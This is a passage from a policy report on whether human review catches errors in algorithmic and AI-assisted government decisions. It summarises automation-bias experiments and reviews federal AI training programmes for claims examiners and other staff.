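In an online experiment by Sele and Chugunova, 292 participants chose whether to take a prediction from an algorithm or from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time on average, and seven percentage points more often when they could adjust its prediction. But they were less likely to adjust the least accurate predictions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason to doubt that human oversight corrects errors, which is a common justification for it.

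The result also gives some support to Green's concern about false reassurance. Being able to intervene made people more willing to use the algorithm, although they did not intervene where it would have helped most. But the participants were not officials, and adjusting a number is different from deciding whether someone gets a benefit.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while the combinations did relatively better at creating content.

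When people were better than the AI at the task, people and AI together outperformed either alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

In one experiment, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews with help from an AI. The AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone were right 55% of the time, but together they reached only 69%. For every 100 reviews, people introduced four more errors than they corrected. In another experiment, people identified birds in photographs. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, and together they reached 90%. For every 100 photographs, people corrected 17 more of the AI's errors than they introduced.

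An agency gets the most from human review when its staff are already good at the task without the software. For example, someone who knows birds well can use the software's suggestion when she is unsure and reject it when she recognises the species. But if she can barely recognise a fake review, she will often be wrong when she disagrees with software that is better at it.

The meta-analysis does not show that agencies should remove staff from government decisions. People working with software also did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, so software can still improve on unaided staff even when the combination does no better than the software alone. An agency can only compare staff with the software alone if it knows how accurate the software is on real cases. Michigan learned how accurate MiDAS was only after the system had led to accusations against tens of thousands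 of people.

### Experienced staff and real applications

Lee and colleagues ran their experiment in 2022 with trained admissions officers who were deciding real applications at a highly selective American university. Because deliberately showing officers a misleading score would have been unethical, the researchers built two models of similar accuracy, one trained on one year of past applications and the other on two. Each model scored every applicant's likelihood of admission from 1 to 10, and the researchers randomly chose which score the officers saw.

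The models gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants (73%). For these applicants, the only systematic difference between the groups was whether officers saw the higher or the lower score. Applicants whose higher score was shown were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference that is not statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears, because the university admitted so few people. Among applicants the models disagreed about, it admitted about 4.0% when the lower score was displayed and 4.4% when the higher one was, a relative increase of about a tenth. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 1.1, so displaying the higher score could have raised an applicant's chances by as much as a quarter. On the other hand, the researchers found no positive effect among applicants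 whom at least one model scored 9 or 10, where admission was most likely. The effect also did not grow steadily with the gap between the two scores.

The officers may also have paid little attention to the scores. Lee and colleagues describe the scores as meaningful inputs because applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in. But the models predicted admission from the university's past decisions, so this correlation would appear even if no officer looked at the scores. A third group of applications without scores would have shown whether the tool changed decisions.

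The experiment also could not test whether officers catch errors, because neither score was known to be wrong and admissions decisions have no single right answer. It does show that experienced staff can make decisions that depend little on which of two plausible scores they see. The officers had recommendation letters, which the models did not use, and the university never admitted or rejected anyone on the score alone.

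Lee and colleagues summarise further evidence from real court decisions. In a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues, giving judges a risk assessment before trial had little overall effect on their decisions. Stevenson and Doleac found that risk scores influenced sentencing in Virginia, but judges were lenient to young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time.

Discretion did not always make decisions fairer. Albright studied a Kentucky reform that recommended a default bail decision based on a risk score. Judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. This was not a randomised experiment, but it suggests that officials can be selective about when they override advice, as well as when they follow it.

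### Biased advice on résumés

Researchers at the University of Washington found much stronger effects when they simulated biased AI advice in hiring. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names or affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled their race. Participants first chose without advice, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. They largely copied the bias, favouring the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time.

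The researchers simulated the recommendations so that they could control the amount of bias, and they based that amount on their earlier tests of three common AI systems. The experiment is therefore relevant to language models that screen résumés, although participants did not use a live model or read a long argument from one.

The candidates' equal qualifications probably explain much of the contrast with the recruiters in Italy and Germany. If four candidates are equally good, a participant has no obvious reason to reject the software's choice, so even a weak recommendation can decide the outcome. Each choice also looks acceptable on its own, so a reviewer who sees one vacancy at a time cannot detect the bias without comparing many decisions.

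### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the researchers compared different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared software with a human expert, Lee and colleagues compared a high score with a low one, and Vaccaro's team compared people and AI together with the better of the two alone. All three results could hold in the same office, where staff might treat software and colleagues alike, ignore small differences in scores, and make more mistakes than the software would on its own.

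It also matters whether people have information that the model lacks. The recruiters in the European experiment saw the same facts as the model and could not predict who would be good at sums, so they had no sound basis for overriding it. The admissions officers had evidence that the models lacked, as did the screeners in Allegheny County who caught wrong risk scores. Lee and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, in which an estimated two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information from outside the algorithm.

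Some errors are easier to see than others. The Dutch participants had evidence in front of them that contradicted the prediction. In the European experiment, the only hint of discrimination was in the description of the model and its grades for gender and nationality, and participants often had other reasons to prefer the same applicant.

A professional background does not guarantee skill at the task in an experiment. About 44% of the European participants had more than five years' experience, but recruiters don't normally use a six-line profile to choose someone to add up numbers. The admissions officers, by contrast, were doing their usual work.

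Finally, the participants faced very different consequences for mistakes than federal examiners do. The European recruiters earned about €6 each on average and the bankers about €4.40, and nobody asked them to defend a choice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which holding people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias, while complex tasks and time pressure could increase over-reliance. Federal examiners often face all of these conditions at once, because they answer for their decisions but also have long files and a queue of other claims.

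### Which results apply to federal staff

The evidence from admissions offices and courts applies best to experienced officials who make real decisions with information the software lacks. The European experiment is closer to résumé screening, especially if officials see only a short profile and a grade. It suggests that warning officials that a tool may discriminate will not be enough to stop its bias from affecting their choices.

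ICE's risk tool is more like the Kentucky reform, because both gave officials a default. An agency using such a system should count overrides and also compare them across groups of people with similar records.

None of these experiments tested summaries that leave out evidence, which is the problem VA's inspectors found. The hotel-review result may not apply to an examiner working from such a summary, because she can improve on the software by opening the file.

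An agency could adapt the admissions experiment to test this. Suppose SSA has two equally accurate programs for summarising medical records. It could randomly choose which summary each examiner sees, then find the claims where only one summary included an important operation. If examiners approved 50% of these claims when the summary they saw included the operation and 40% when it did not, they were relying on the summary for facts they should have found in the file. SSA could then reopen the denied claims where the examiner's summary had left out the operation.

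The test would need many claims, because Lee and colleagues had a wide margin of error even with 14,305 applications, but SSA handles far more claims than that. The test would not reveal evidence that both programs missed, so SSA would still need an independent review of complete files.

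## Experiments on whether training improves oversight

If SSA found that its examiners relied too heavily on summaries, the obvious remedy would be to train them. OMB also requires agencies to train the people who operate high-impact systems. But an agency could offer at least four kinds of training, and they may have quite different effects:

- **General AI literacy** covers how AI systems work and where they tend to fail. An examiner might learn that a language model can invent a plausible diagnosis.
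- **Warnings about automation bias** tell staff that people tend to follow software too readily, and explain how to avoid it.
- **Practice on failures** has staff use the system on cases it gets wrong, then shows them what they missed.
- **Subject training** teaches the work itself, such as how to rate hypertension from a set of blood pressure readings.

### Warning people about automation bias

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a warning. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, details what appears to be the same experiment.

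In the experiment, 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. An automated aid told them when to press. It failed to mention six events, so participants could make up to six omission errors, and it gave six wrong instructions, so they could make up to six commission errors. All the students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

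The students received one of three sets of instructions about checking the aid.

| What the instructions said | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must check it | 3.31 (55%) |
| You must check it, because people over-rely on such aids and make two kinds of error | 2.59 (43%) |

The full warning reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the mildest instructions. Telling students only that they must check the aid made no statistically significant difference. None of the instructions reduced omission errors, and students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not flag.

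One possible explanation is that a wrong instruction gives people something specific to check. If the aid reports that a gauge is in the red zone, a student who remembers the warning can look at that gauge. To catch an event the aid missed, she has to keep watching all the gauges without a prompt. VA's processors had the same difficulty when a summary sheet left out a blood pressure reading.

Believing that a system is unreliable is also not enough to stop people from relying on it. In another of Skitka's experiments, students thought the aid detected about 81% of events, when it detected 94%. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to mention, while students who had no aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six.

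Skitka measured errors only on the 12 events where the aid failed, so an agency cannot tell from her results whether the warned students also ignored more of the aid's correct instructions. She also tested the students shortly after warning them, so the effect may not last even a week.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the warned students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. But a benefits agency would still have good reason to want a one-third reduction in commission errors, provided its staff did not also start rejecting correct outputs.

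### Practising on cases where the system fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared people who had experienced a system's failures with people who had only been told that it could fail. The participants, 23 engineering students, ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the aid by opening displays of tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

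All the students practised finding faults by hand on the first day. On the second, they learned to use the aid, and the researchers told them all that it could fail and that they should check it. The aid worked perfectly throughout training for half of the students. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and the researchers gave them feedback on the faults they had detected.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and finally gave a false diagnosis.

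| | Only heard that the aid could fail | Had seen it miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice on failures therefore greatly reduced omission errors, unlike the warning in Skitka's experiment. Participants who had seen the aid miss faults also opened the displays more often when there was no alarm, about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the others. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference at the first missed fault is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

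However, the practice did not help with the false diagnosis. Participants had learned that the aid could miss a fault, but they did not check its diagnoses any more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which people who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not check more often when the aid was silent.

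An agency's practice cases would therefore need to include every important type of failure. If VA trained processors only on sheets with absurd dates or duplicate readings, they might become very good at spotting those errors but still accept a sheet that left a reading out. Some of the practice sheets should look perfect but omit evidence in the file.

On the second missed fault, the untrained group did almost as well as the trained one, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. In the simulation, a missed fault pushed oxygen or pressure out of its safe range, so participants could see that something had gone wrong. A claims examiner who overlooks a missing operation report usually gets no such signal, so practice cases with feedback are more useful to her.

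### Does general knowledge of AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries to see how knowledge of AI relates to reliance on it. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

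Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single index of AI background. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

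The survey does not establish that a short AI course could make reliance worse by moving staff from ignorance to overconfidence, although this result might suggest it. First, the result is a correlation. The researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, and people who follow AI news or write code differ from other people in many ways. Second, the researchers counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, and changing answers more often leads to worse decisions only if people change them in the wrong cases. Third, the fall at the top of the scale depends on relatively few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

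In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where AI is part of the curriculum. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets are more like federal staff than the participants in the other experiments described here, because they will enter public service as army officers.

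When the AI gave wrong advice that participants could have checked, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex. The cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often if they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this description made almost no difference to the public.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that AI training was responsible. The army selects its cadets and gives them years of military instruction. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and were much better at the task in practice rounds (77% correct compared with 52%). AI background doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Kahn and colleagues included it in their analysis, it did not predict who would follow wrong advice, and the gap between the cadets and the public remained.

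The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. In about 44% of rounds with AI advice, the advice was right and the cadets kept their original answer, compared with 45% for the public. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a form of under-reliance. But judging by the number of rounds they analysed, they seem to have also counted people whose original answer was already right. They acknowledge that someone might keep her answer because she is confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

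Ignoring the advice also did little harm in this experiment, because the AI was right only about half the time in a task with two possible answers, so its recommendations were uninformative on average. An examiner who was equally reluctant to follow a system that is right 90% of the time would reject many correct outputs.

A randomised trial of doctors gives clearer reason for caution about relying on AI literacy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how, in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

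The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to receive ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered and half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The training was not randomised. Other doctors, who did not know which group each answer came from, graded the quality of the diagnostic reasoning.

| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
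| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages cover all six cases, so they probably understate the harm in the three with errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap was twice as large in the cases with errors. Doctors who saw wrong advice would then have chosen the correct diagnosis in about 62% of those cases, compared with about 90% for doctors who saw good advice.

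After 20 hours of AI-literacy training, doctors in the trial were still misled by some wrong recommendations. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have done just as badly, or they might have done much worse, in which case the course prevented many errors. The trial is therefore not evidence that an agency's AI course works or that such courses are useless.

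### Training in the subject itself

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, across experiments, people improved on an AI's results when they were better than the AI at the task. This is the best reason to expect subject training to help. Reviewers also need subject knowledge to use the other kinds of training. A VA processor who has learned to distrust summary sheets still can't correct one unless she knows how many blood pressure readings a rating requires.

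But subject knowledge did not stop about three-quarters of the students in the spacecraft experiment from accepting the aid's false diagnosis. All of the students had practised diagnosing faults without the aid. Most of those who accepted the false diagnosis had not looked at enough evidence. During the earlier faults, they had opened about 49% of the relevant readings, while those who later rejected it had opened 89%.

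About a fifth of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. More practice in interpreting the readings might have helped these students. It would probably have helped the others less, because they had not opened all the readings they needed.

The aircraft experiments provide weaker evidence. In the nine-country survey, people who did better in the practice rounds were slightly less likely to change their answer after AI advice, by about one percentage point for each extra correct answer. This made them less likely to be misled by wrong advice, but also less likely to correct their own mistakes when the advice was right. Among the cadets and their comparison group, practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice. None of these experiments gave subject training to some participants and withheld it from others, so they cannot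 show how much such training would improve a reviewer's overrides.

### Changing the task instead of the person

Instead of training reviewers, an agency could change the screen, file or deadline they work with, but the simplest of these changes have not worked well in experiments.

Skitka tested two of them, a "Verify" prompt and working in pairs, alongside the warnings. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. This had no effect, perhaps because a message that appears every time doesn't help people identify which instruction is wrong. Working in pairs did not help either, although each pilot's partner was also responsible for monitoring the gauges. The partner also had multiplication problems to solve, but a second official who signs off on claims usually has other work too. A second signature is therefore not a reliable safeguard, at least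 if both people rely on the same output.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers made airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, but this did not significantly change how they performed. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had imposed accountability on them. These pilots may simply have been more careful. The result is a reason to be cautious about the research mentioned earlier, in which accountability reduced automation bias.

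More specific prompts may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six fictional cases alongside ChatGPT's recommendations, some of which were deliberately wrong. Doctors who also saw information about the model's accuracy and a traffic-light rating for its recommendations scored significantly higher. Unlike the word "Verify", a red light shows reviewers where to look, but it helps only if the ratings are reliable. If a summary tool shows a green light whenever it has read the typed pages successfully, an examiner may be even less likely to look for the handwritten pages it missed.

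An agency could also have staff decide before they see the output, as suggested earlier for résumé screening. Participants in both aircraft experiments decided first, but neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so the experiments do not show whether deciding first reduces errors. A reviewer who decides first may keep her own wrong answer when the output is correct. She also has to do the whole job herself, so the agency saves little time.

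Deciding first does make it easier to measure how the software affects an examiner's decisions. Suppose an examiner records her own answer in 200 cases, and an independent review later finds that 160 were right. After seeing the outputs, she changes 20 wrong answers to right ones and eight right answers to wrong ones, so she finishes with 172 right. The agency can see that the software helped her overall but misled her eight times. It couldn't tell either from her final answers alone. To limit the extra work, the agency could ask for first answers in a small random sample of cases.

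### A test of whether a course works

An agency could test whether its training improves oversight by planting known errors among correct outputs and recording which outputs staff override. The test needs correct outputs because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The agency would also need to repeat the test months later, since the laboratory experiments on warnings and practice measured only what people did soon afterwards.

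In the following design, a benefits agency tests a one-day course on 100 examiners:

1. Experienced staff independently review old claims and agree on the correct decisions.
2. The agency pairs each claim with an output from its software. It uses the software's real mistakes where it can, and makes 10% of the outputs wrong to match the error rate in live work. A much higher rate would put examiners on their guard.
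3. Half of the wrong outputs contain a visible error, such as an impossible date. The other half leave out important evidence.
4. The agency randomly chooses 50 examiners to take the course now. The other 50 take it after the last test.
5. Each examiner decides 40 claims before the course, 40 just after it and 40 six months later, with the usual time limit. The three sets are equally difficult, and different examiners receive them in a different order.

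Each group then handles 200 wrong outputs and 1,800 right ones per round. The results below are invented to show how the agency could interpret them.

| Group and time | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course, before | 80 (40%) | 36 (2%) | 156 |
| Course, just after | 140 (70%) | 126 (7%) | 186 |
| Course, six months later | 130 (65%) | 45 (2.5%) | 115 |
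| No course, before | 80 (40%) | 36 (2%) | 156 |
| No course, just after | 84 (42%) | 36 (2%) | 152 |
| No course, six months later | 84 (42%) | 36 (2%) | 152 |

The course made decisions worse at first, because examiners corrected 60 more wrong outputs but changed 90 more right ones to wrong ones. If the agency counted only corrected errors, it would miss this and see the course as an immediate success. The examiners still left fewer than the 200 errors that the software would have made without any review, so they passed the test in the override arithmetic.

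Six months later, the examiners were rejecting fewer good outputs and had kept most of their skill at finding bad ones. An agency that tested them only in the first week would have scrapped a useful course. Conversely, a large early improvement could disappear by the next test.

The group without the course shows how much of the change would have happened anyway, for instance because examiners got used to the test. After six months, the trained group left 37 fewer errors than the untrained group. With 2,000 decisions in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of about 30, or a larger one if a few examiners account for most of the errors. The agency should treat the result as promising and repeat the test with more people before relying on the course.

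It should also count visible errors and omissions separately. Suppose that after six months the trained examiners corrected 92 of the 100 visible errors but only 38 of the 100 omissions, while the untrained examiners corrected 48 and 36. Almost all of the improvement would then be in visible errors. The agency could add practice on incomplete summaries to the course, but until a new test showed that this worked, it would still need examiners to search the original files.

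Examiners may be more careful when they know they are being tested. The agency could reduce this effect by mixing the old claims into their normal queue and telling them in advance that it will sometimes do so. It would have to intercept those decisions before any letters or payments went out. It should use the results to judge the course, not to punish individual examiners, because staff who fear a penalty for missing a planted error have a reason to override outputs they would otherwise accept.

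## Federal training programmes and the staff left to review

Federal training programmes tend to teach staff how to use AI tools, which is a different skill from checking a system's output. They also mostly record simple measures, such as how many people attended. An agency could plant known errors among real claims to learn whether its training helps examiners catch them.

An official who asks a chatbot to draft a letter chooses the question, sees the whole answer and can try again. A VA processor who receives a summary of a medical file did not write the instructions that produced it and may not know which records the software searched. Even if she is good at writing prompts, she could miss a blood pressure reading that the summary leaves out.

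### Who the programmes are for

The AI Training Act of 2022 requires OMB to provide AI training for the acquisition workforce, the officials who plan, make and manage agency purchases. The training must cover how AI works, its benefits and its risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy. OMB must also have a way to measure participation and collect feedback.

A contracting officer who takes this training might demand better evidence of accuracy before her agency buys a tool. That could spare reviewers many errors, but it wouldn't teach them to find the errors that remain. Most examiners who decide claims are also not part of the acquisition workforce.

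The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, has run a wider series called the *AI Training Series for Government Employees*. The series has separate tracks for acquisition staff, for leaders and policy staff, and for technical specialists, but none for people who decide individual cases. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) listed a course with the same name on its learning site, although it planned to close that site after July 2025.

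OPM also gave its own introductory series to nearly 18,000 employees, supervisors and executives in more than 100 agencies, according to OPM's *Artificial Intelligence*. That is less than 1% of a civilian workforce of about two million. The series was meant to prepare participants to discuss AI and use approved tools effectively.

The current version, OPM's *2026 AI Training*, consists of ten files that any agency can load into its own learning system. OPM says the training aims to provide foundational knowledge, with a focus on responsible and effective use, but its download page has no syllabus. The file names are dated 6 August 2025, a year before OPM issued its guidance on résumé screening. An agency that relies on that guidance would probably have to add its own lesson on reviewing applications independently.

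Individual agencies offer similar introductions. New foreign service officers at the State Department take a module on which AI tools to use and how not to use them, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. At the Interior Department, OSMRE's *Foundation* describes a course on AI concepts, their history, and how to use AI productively while managing its risks.

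### What Commerce teaches all its staff

The Department of Commerce requires every federal employee it has to take an introductory course, and it publishes the full text. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI at Work* (2026) explains terms such as machine learning, describes what current AI can do, and covers risks such as bias, invented facts, data leaks and copyright claims. It then sets out three steps for checking an AI answer:

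1. Pull out the specific facts, dates and names.
2. Search for them on trusted websites, such as government sites or well-known news outlets.
3. For images and videos, look for a digital label that shows whether someone made them with AI.

This advice is sensible for an employee who has asked a chatbot when a law took effect, but much less useful for checking a summary of a claimant's medical file. No trusted website will show whether the claimant had spinal surgery in March, and an employee who searched for it could expose private information. The method also checks only the facts in the summary, so it can catch a surgery that the summary wrongly includes but not one that it omits.

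The course does cover automation bias and attributes it to how confident AI sounds. That may explain why people believe a chatbot, but the Allegheny tool displayed only a number from 1 to 20, and VA's summary sheets were lists of readings. Staff taught to distrust a confident tone may not think to question a number or a list.

The course has ten quiz questions. Four are about privacy and confidential information, two about security, two about AI terms and capabilities, one about copyright and one about automation bias. For the last, employees have to identify which of four situations is an example of automation bias, but they never have to find an error in an output.

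The quiz is also easy to pass without learning much. In the published text the right answer is always B or C, so an employee who chose B every time would get six out of ten. At least one wrong answer is easy to rule out without any training, because it suggests typing in capital letters so that the AI doesn't recognise your voice.

Commerce wrote the course for its whole workforce, most of whom will never review a decision about a benefit or a job applicant. Learning not to paste confidential files into a public chatbot is useful, but the department should not treat completing the course as evidence that an employee can catch a system's errors.

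### Six skills for checking an output

The errors at VA, in Michigan and elsewhere suggest that a reviewer needs six skills. The table compares these skills with Commerce's course, using a disability claim for most of the examples.

| Skill | Example | Commerce's course |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the governing law | How many blood pressure readings a rating requires | Tells staff to follow the law but does not teach the rules for a particular decision |
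| Reading source records | Finding an operation report that the summary omits | Not covered; staff learn to check facts on websites |
| Knowing the system's typical faults | The tool often misses handwritten notes | General faults only, such as invented facts |
| Reasoning about error rates | Judging what a fraud flag means when fraud is rare | Not covered |
| Writing a justification | Naming the different symptoms behind two ratings | Not covered |
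| Reporting a pattern of errors | Telling the system's managers that it keeps missing one clinic's records | One line telling staff to report questionable outputs |

The first two skills are specific to each job, so staff have to learn them from their own agency. A general AI course can't cover every job's rules, such as VA's rating schedule and the hiring rules for budget analysts. The second skill also matters in hiring, because OPM's exemption for résumé screening depends on it.

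An agency has to know a system's typical faults before it can teach them to reviewers, and it may depend on a contractor for that information. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the federal AI uses in operation in 2025 for which agencies reported who developed the system. A contract could require the vendor to share its test results and warn the agency when an update changes how the tool behaves. Training for acquisition staff could help reviewers most by covering these contract terms.

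Reasoning about error rates is the skill reviewers are least likely to learn on the job. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. A system flags 90 of them, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest claims, which is another 495. Only 90 of the 585 flagged claims, about 15%, are fraudulent. An investigator who hasn't seen this arithmetic, and knows only that the system catches 90% of fraud, could easily assume that a flagged claimant is probably guilty.

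Writing a justification is easier to teach. An agency could teach it in an afternoon with real examples, provided it has defined what a valid justification contains. VA had not done this for overrides.

Finally, reviewers need to know whom to tell about a recurring error. Commerce instructs staff to report questionable outputs without naming a person or office to receive the reports or explaining what will happen to them. Teaching staff to spot patterns achieves little if nobody has to respond, as compliance officers found when they objected to Robodebt.

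### Competencies for AI jobs

The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OPM to identify the main competencies for AI-related positions, and in 2023 OPM listed 44 general and 14 technical ones. Federal News Network's *OPM takes first step to identify what federal employees need to know* reports that the general competencies include information management, customer service and contracting. The technical ones include data analysis and "data extraction and transformation", along with social skills such as emotional intelligence and political savvy. OPM drew on a government-wide survey of AI work and on focus groups with experts in AI and human resources.

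In April 2024, OPM followed this with a competency model for AI, data and technology staff and guidance on hiring them for their skills. OPM says the guidance makes these jobs more accessible to people without a traditional academic background.

A VA processor who never builds AI would get limited help from either document. Data analysis could help her understand what a fraud flag means, and managing information is part of working through a long file. But she doesn't need to transform a dataset, and neither data analysis nor managing information would teach her that two ratings can't be based on the same foot pain. An agency that used the list to choose reviewers might hire someone who can build a summary tool but doesn't know how to rate hypertension.

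OPM did what Congress asked, and agencies need specialists who can test a system before reviewers work with it. But it would be a mistake to use OPM's list for specialists as a curriculum for everyone who handles the output of those systems.

A newer OPM project could suit reviewers better. Kupor (2026), in *Federal Workforce Competency Initiative Survey*, announced the next phase of a study that collects information about what jobs involve across federal occupations. OPM plans to use the information for job design, hiring and training, among other purposes. If claims examiners take part and the survey covers how they check software, OPM could learn which records they open and which faults they look for, and then write competencies for that work.

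### How VA manages training for claims processors

Since the most important skills are specific to the job, an agency's existing training may matter more than its AI course. According to Thomas, GAO found problems in 2021 with how VA set goals for processors' training, monitored whether they completed the required courses and assessed the results.

Each gap makes the others harder to fix. Suppose a processor repeatedly schedules medical examinations that the regulations don't allow. If VA doesn't know whether she took the relevant course, VA can't tell whether she still needs to take it or whether the course failed to teach her the rule. And if VA hasn't set a goal for the course, such as halving these mistakes, it has no standard for deciding whether to change the course.

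GAO made ten recommendations, and VA had implemented eight by July 2026, improving its management of the courses. The other two were still open after five years. VA had not yet explained how it would prioritise its efforts to meet its training goals, or shown GAO that it was carrying out its plans to evaluate the training.

The evaluation must also be repeated. VA must often update its training because laws, regulations and eligibility rules change, and its software changes too. A processor who learned in January that a tool misses handwritten notes might waste time searching for them after a June update fixed that fault, and overlook a new fault. NASA officials told GAO that they need resources to maintain training content as the technology develops, which suggests the problem is not confined to VA.

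Agencies could give staff more practice by adapting existing kinds of training. The Small Business Administration, for example, has an AI coach that lets employees rehearse difficult conversations, such as giving performance feedback. VA could use a similar exercise in which processors compare a summary with a short medical file, decide the claim and then see what they missed.

### Retraining staff for a different job

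Most reviewers need better training for the job they already have. Reskilling prepares them for a different job, so it also depends on someone offering them that job.

The Federal Cybersecurity Reskilling Academy is a useful precedent. The government's council of chief information officers launched it as a pilot, and its first class, in 2019, was for federal employees who did not already work in information technology. More than 1,500 people applied for around 30 places, and the organisers chose among them partly by aptitude test. Because the group was so select, even a perfect completion rate would not show how well ordinary staff could learn the material.

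Completing the course did not guarantee a cybersecurity post. Federal qualification standards often require a year of specialised experience at the next lower grade, which a short course cannot provide. An experienced employee in another field might therefore have had to accept a lower grade, and possibly lower pay, to move into cybersecurity. It is unclear how many graduates found new posts, so the academy is better evidence of demand for retraining than of the results of retraining.

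An agency that wanted claims examiners to become specialists in testing AI could create the jobs before training anyone. It might approve ten posts, set their grade, accept experience of deciding claims as a qualification, and then train ten examiners to fill them. A year later it could count how many were still in those posts and how many faults they had found. It would also have to replace the ten examiners to avoid having fewer people deciding claims.

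### What agencies publish about results

Federal agencies publish more about attendance than about what training achieves. OPM gives the number of people who took its introductory series but no test scores. Agencies' learning systems can record who finishes OPM's 2026 course and how they score on any quizzes, but those scores would measure only what staff know about AI. None of the published material on these programmes reports how many wrong outputs staff catch after training, how many correct ones they wrongly override, or whether any improvement lasts.

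GAO's *Human Capital* (2026), an updated guide, is meant to help agencies and the bodies that oversee them assess whether training fits the agency's priorities, whether the agency delivers it efficiently, and whether staff perform better afterwards. Testing whether staff catch planted errors in AI output, before and after a course, would help measure that improvement.

Staff surveys could also show whether employees feel able to check AI output and report errors. From 2026 agencies must run their own annual employee surveys, and OPM has proposed ten common questions for them. None is about AI, according to Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt it. In FedScoop's *Federal AI adoption metrics miss the human factor*, he suggests five extra statements for employees to rate, including that they know how to verify AI-generated information before using it and that they can raise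 concerns about AI errors without suffering for it.

The statement about verification would mostly measure confidence, and the recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment judged their own reliance on a model poorly. The answers would be more useful alongside a test with planted errors. If 90% of examiners believe they can verify a summary but they catch only 40% of the errors, they are dangerously overconfident.

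The statement about raising concerns is a better survey question, because only staff can report whether they feel safe. Tsipursky points out that an employee who has caught an error in an eligibility decision may be giving a valuable warning. A manager who responds by sending her on another AI course has wrongly attributed the system's fault to her.

Agencies can't simply add these questions. OPM has said that they would need separate approval from OMB for any questions beyond the common form.

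### Fewer staff and more systems

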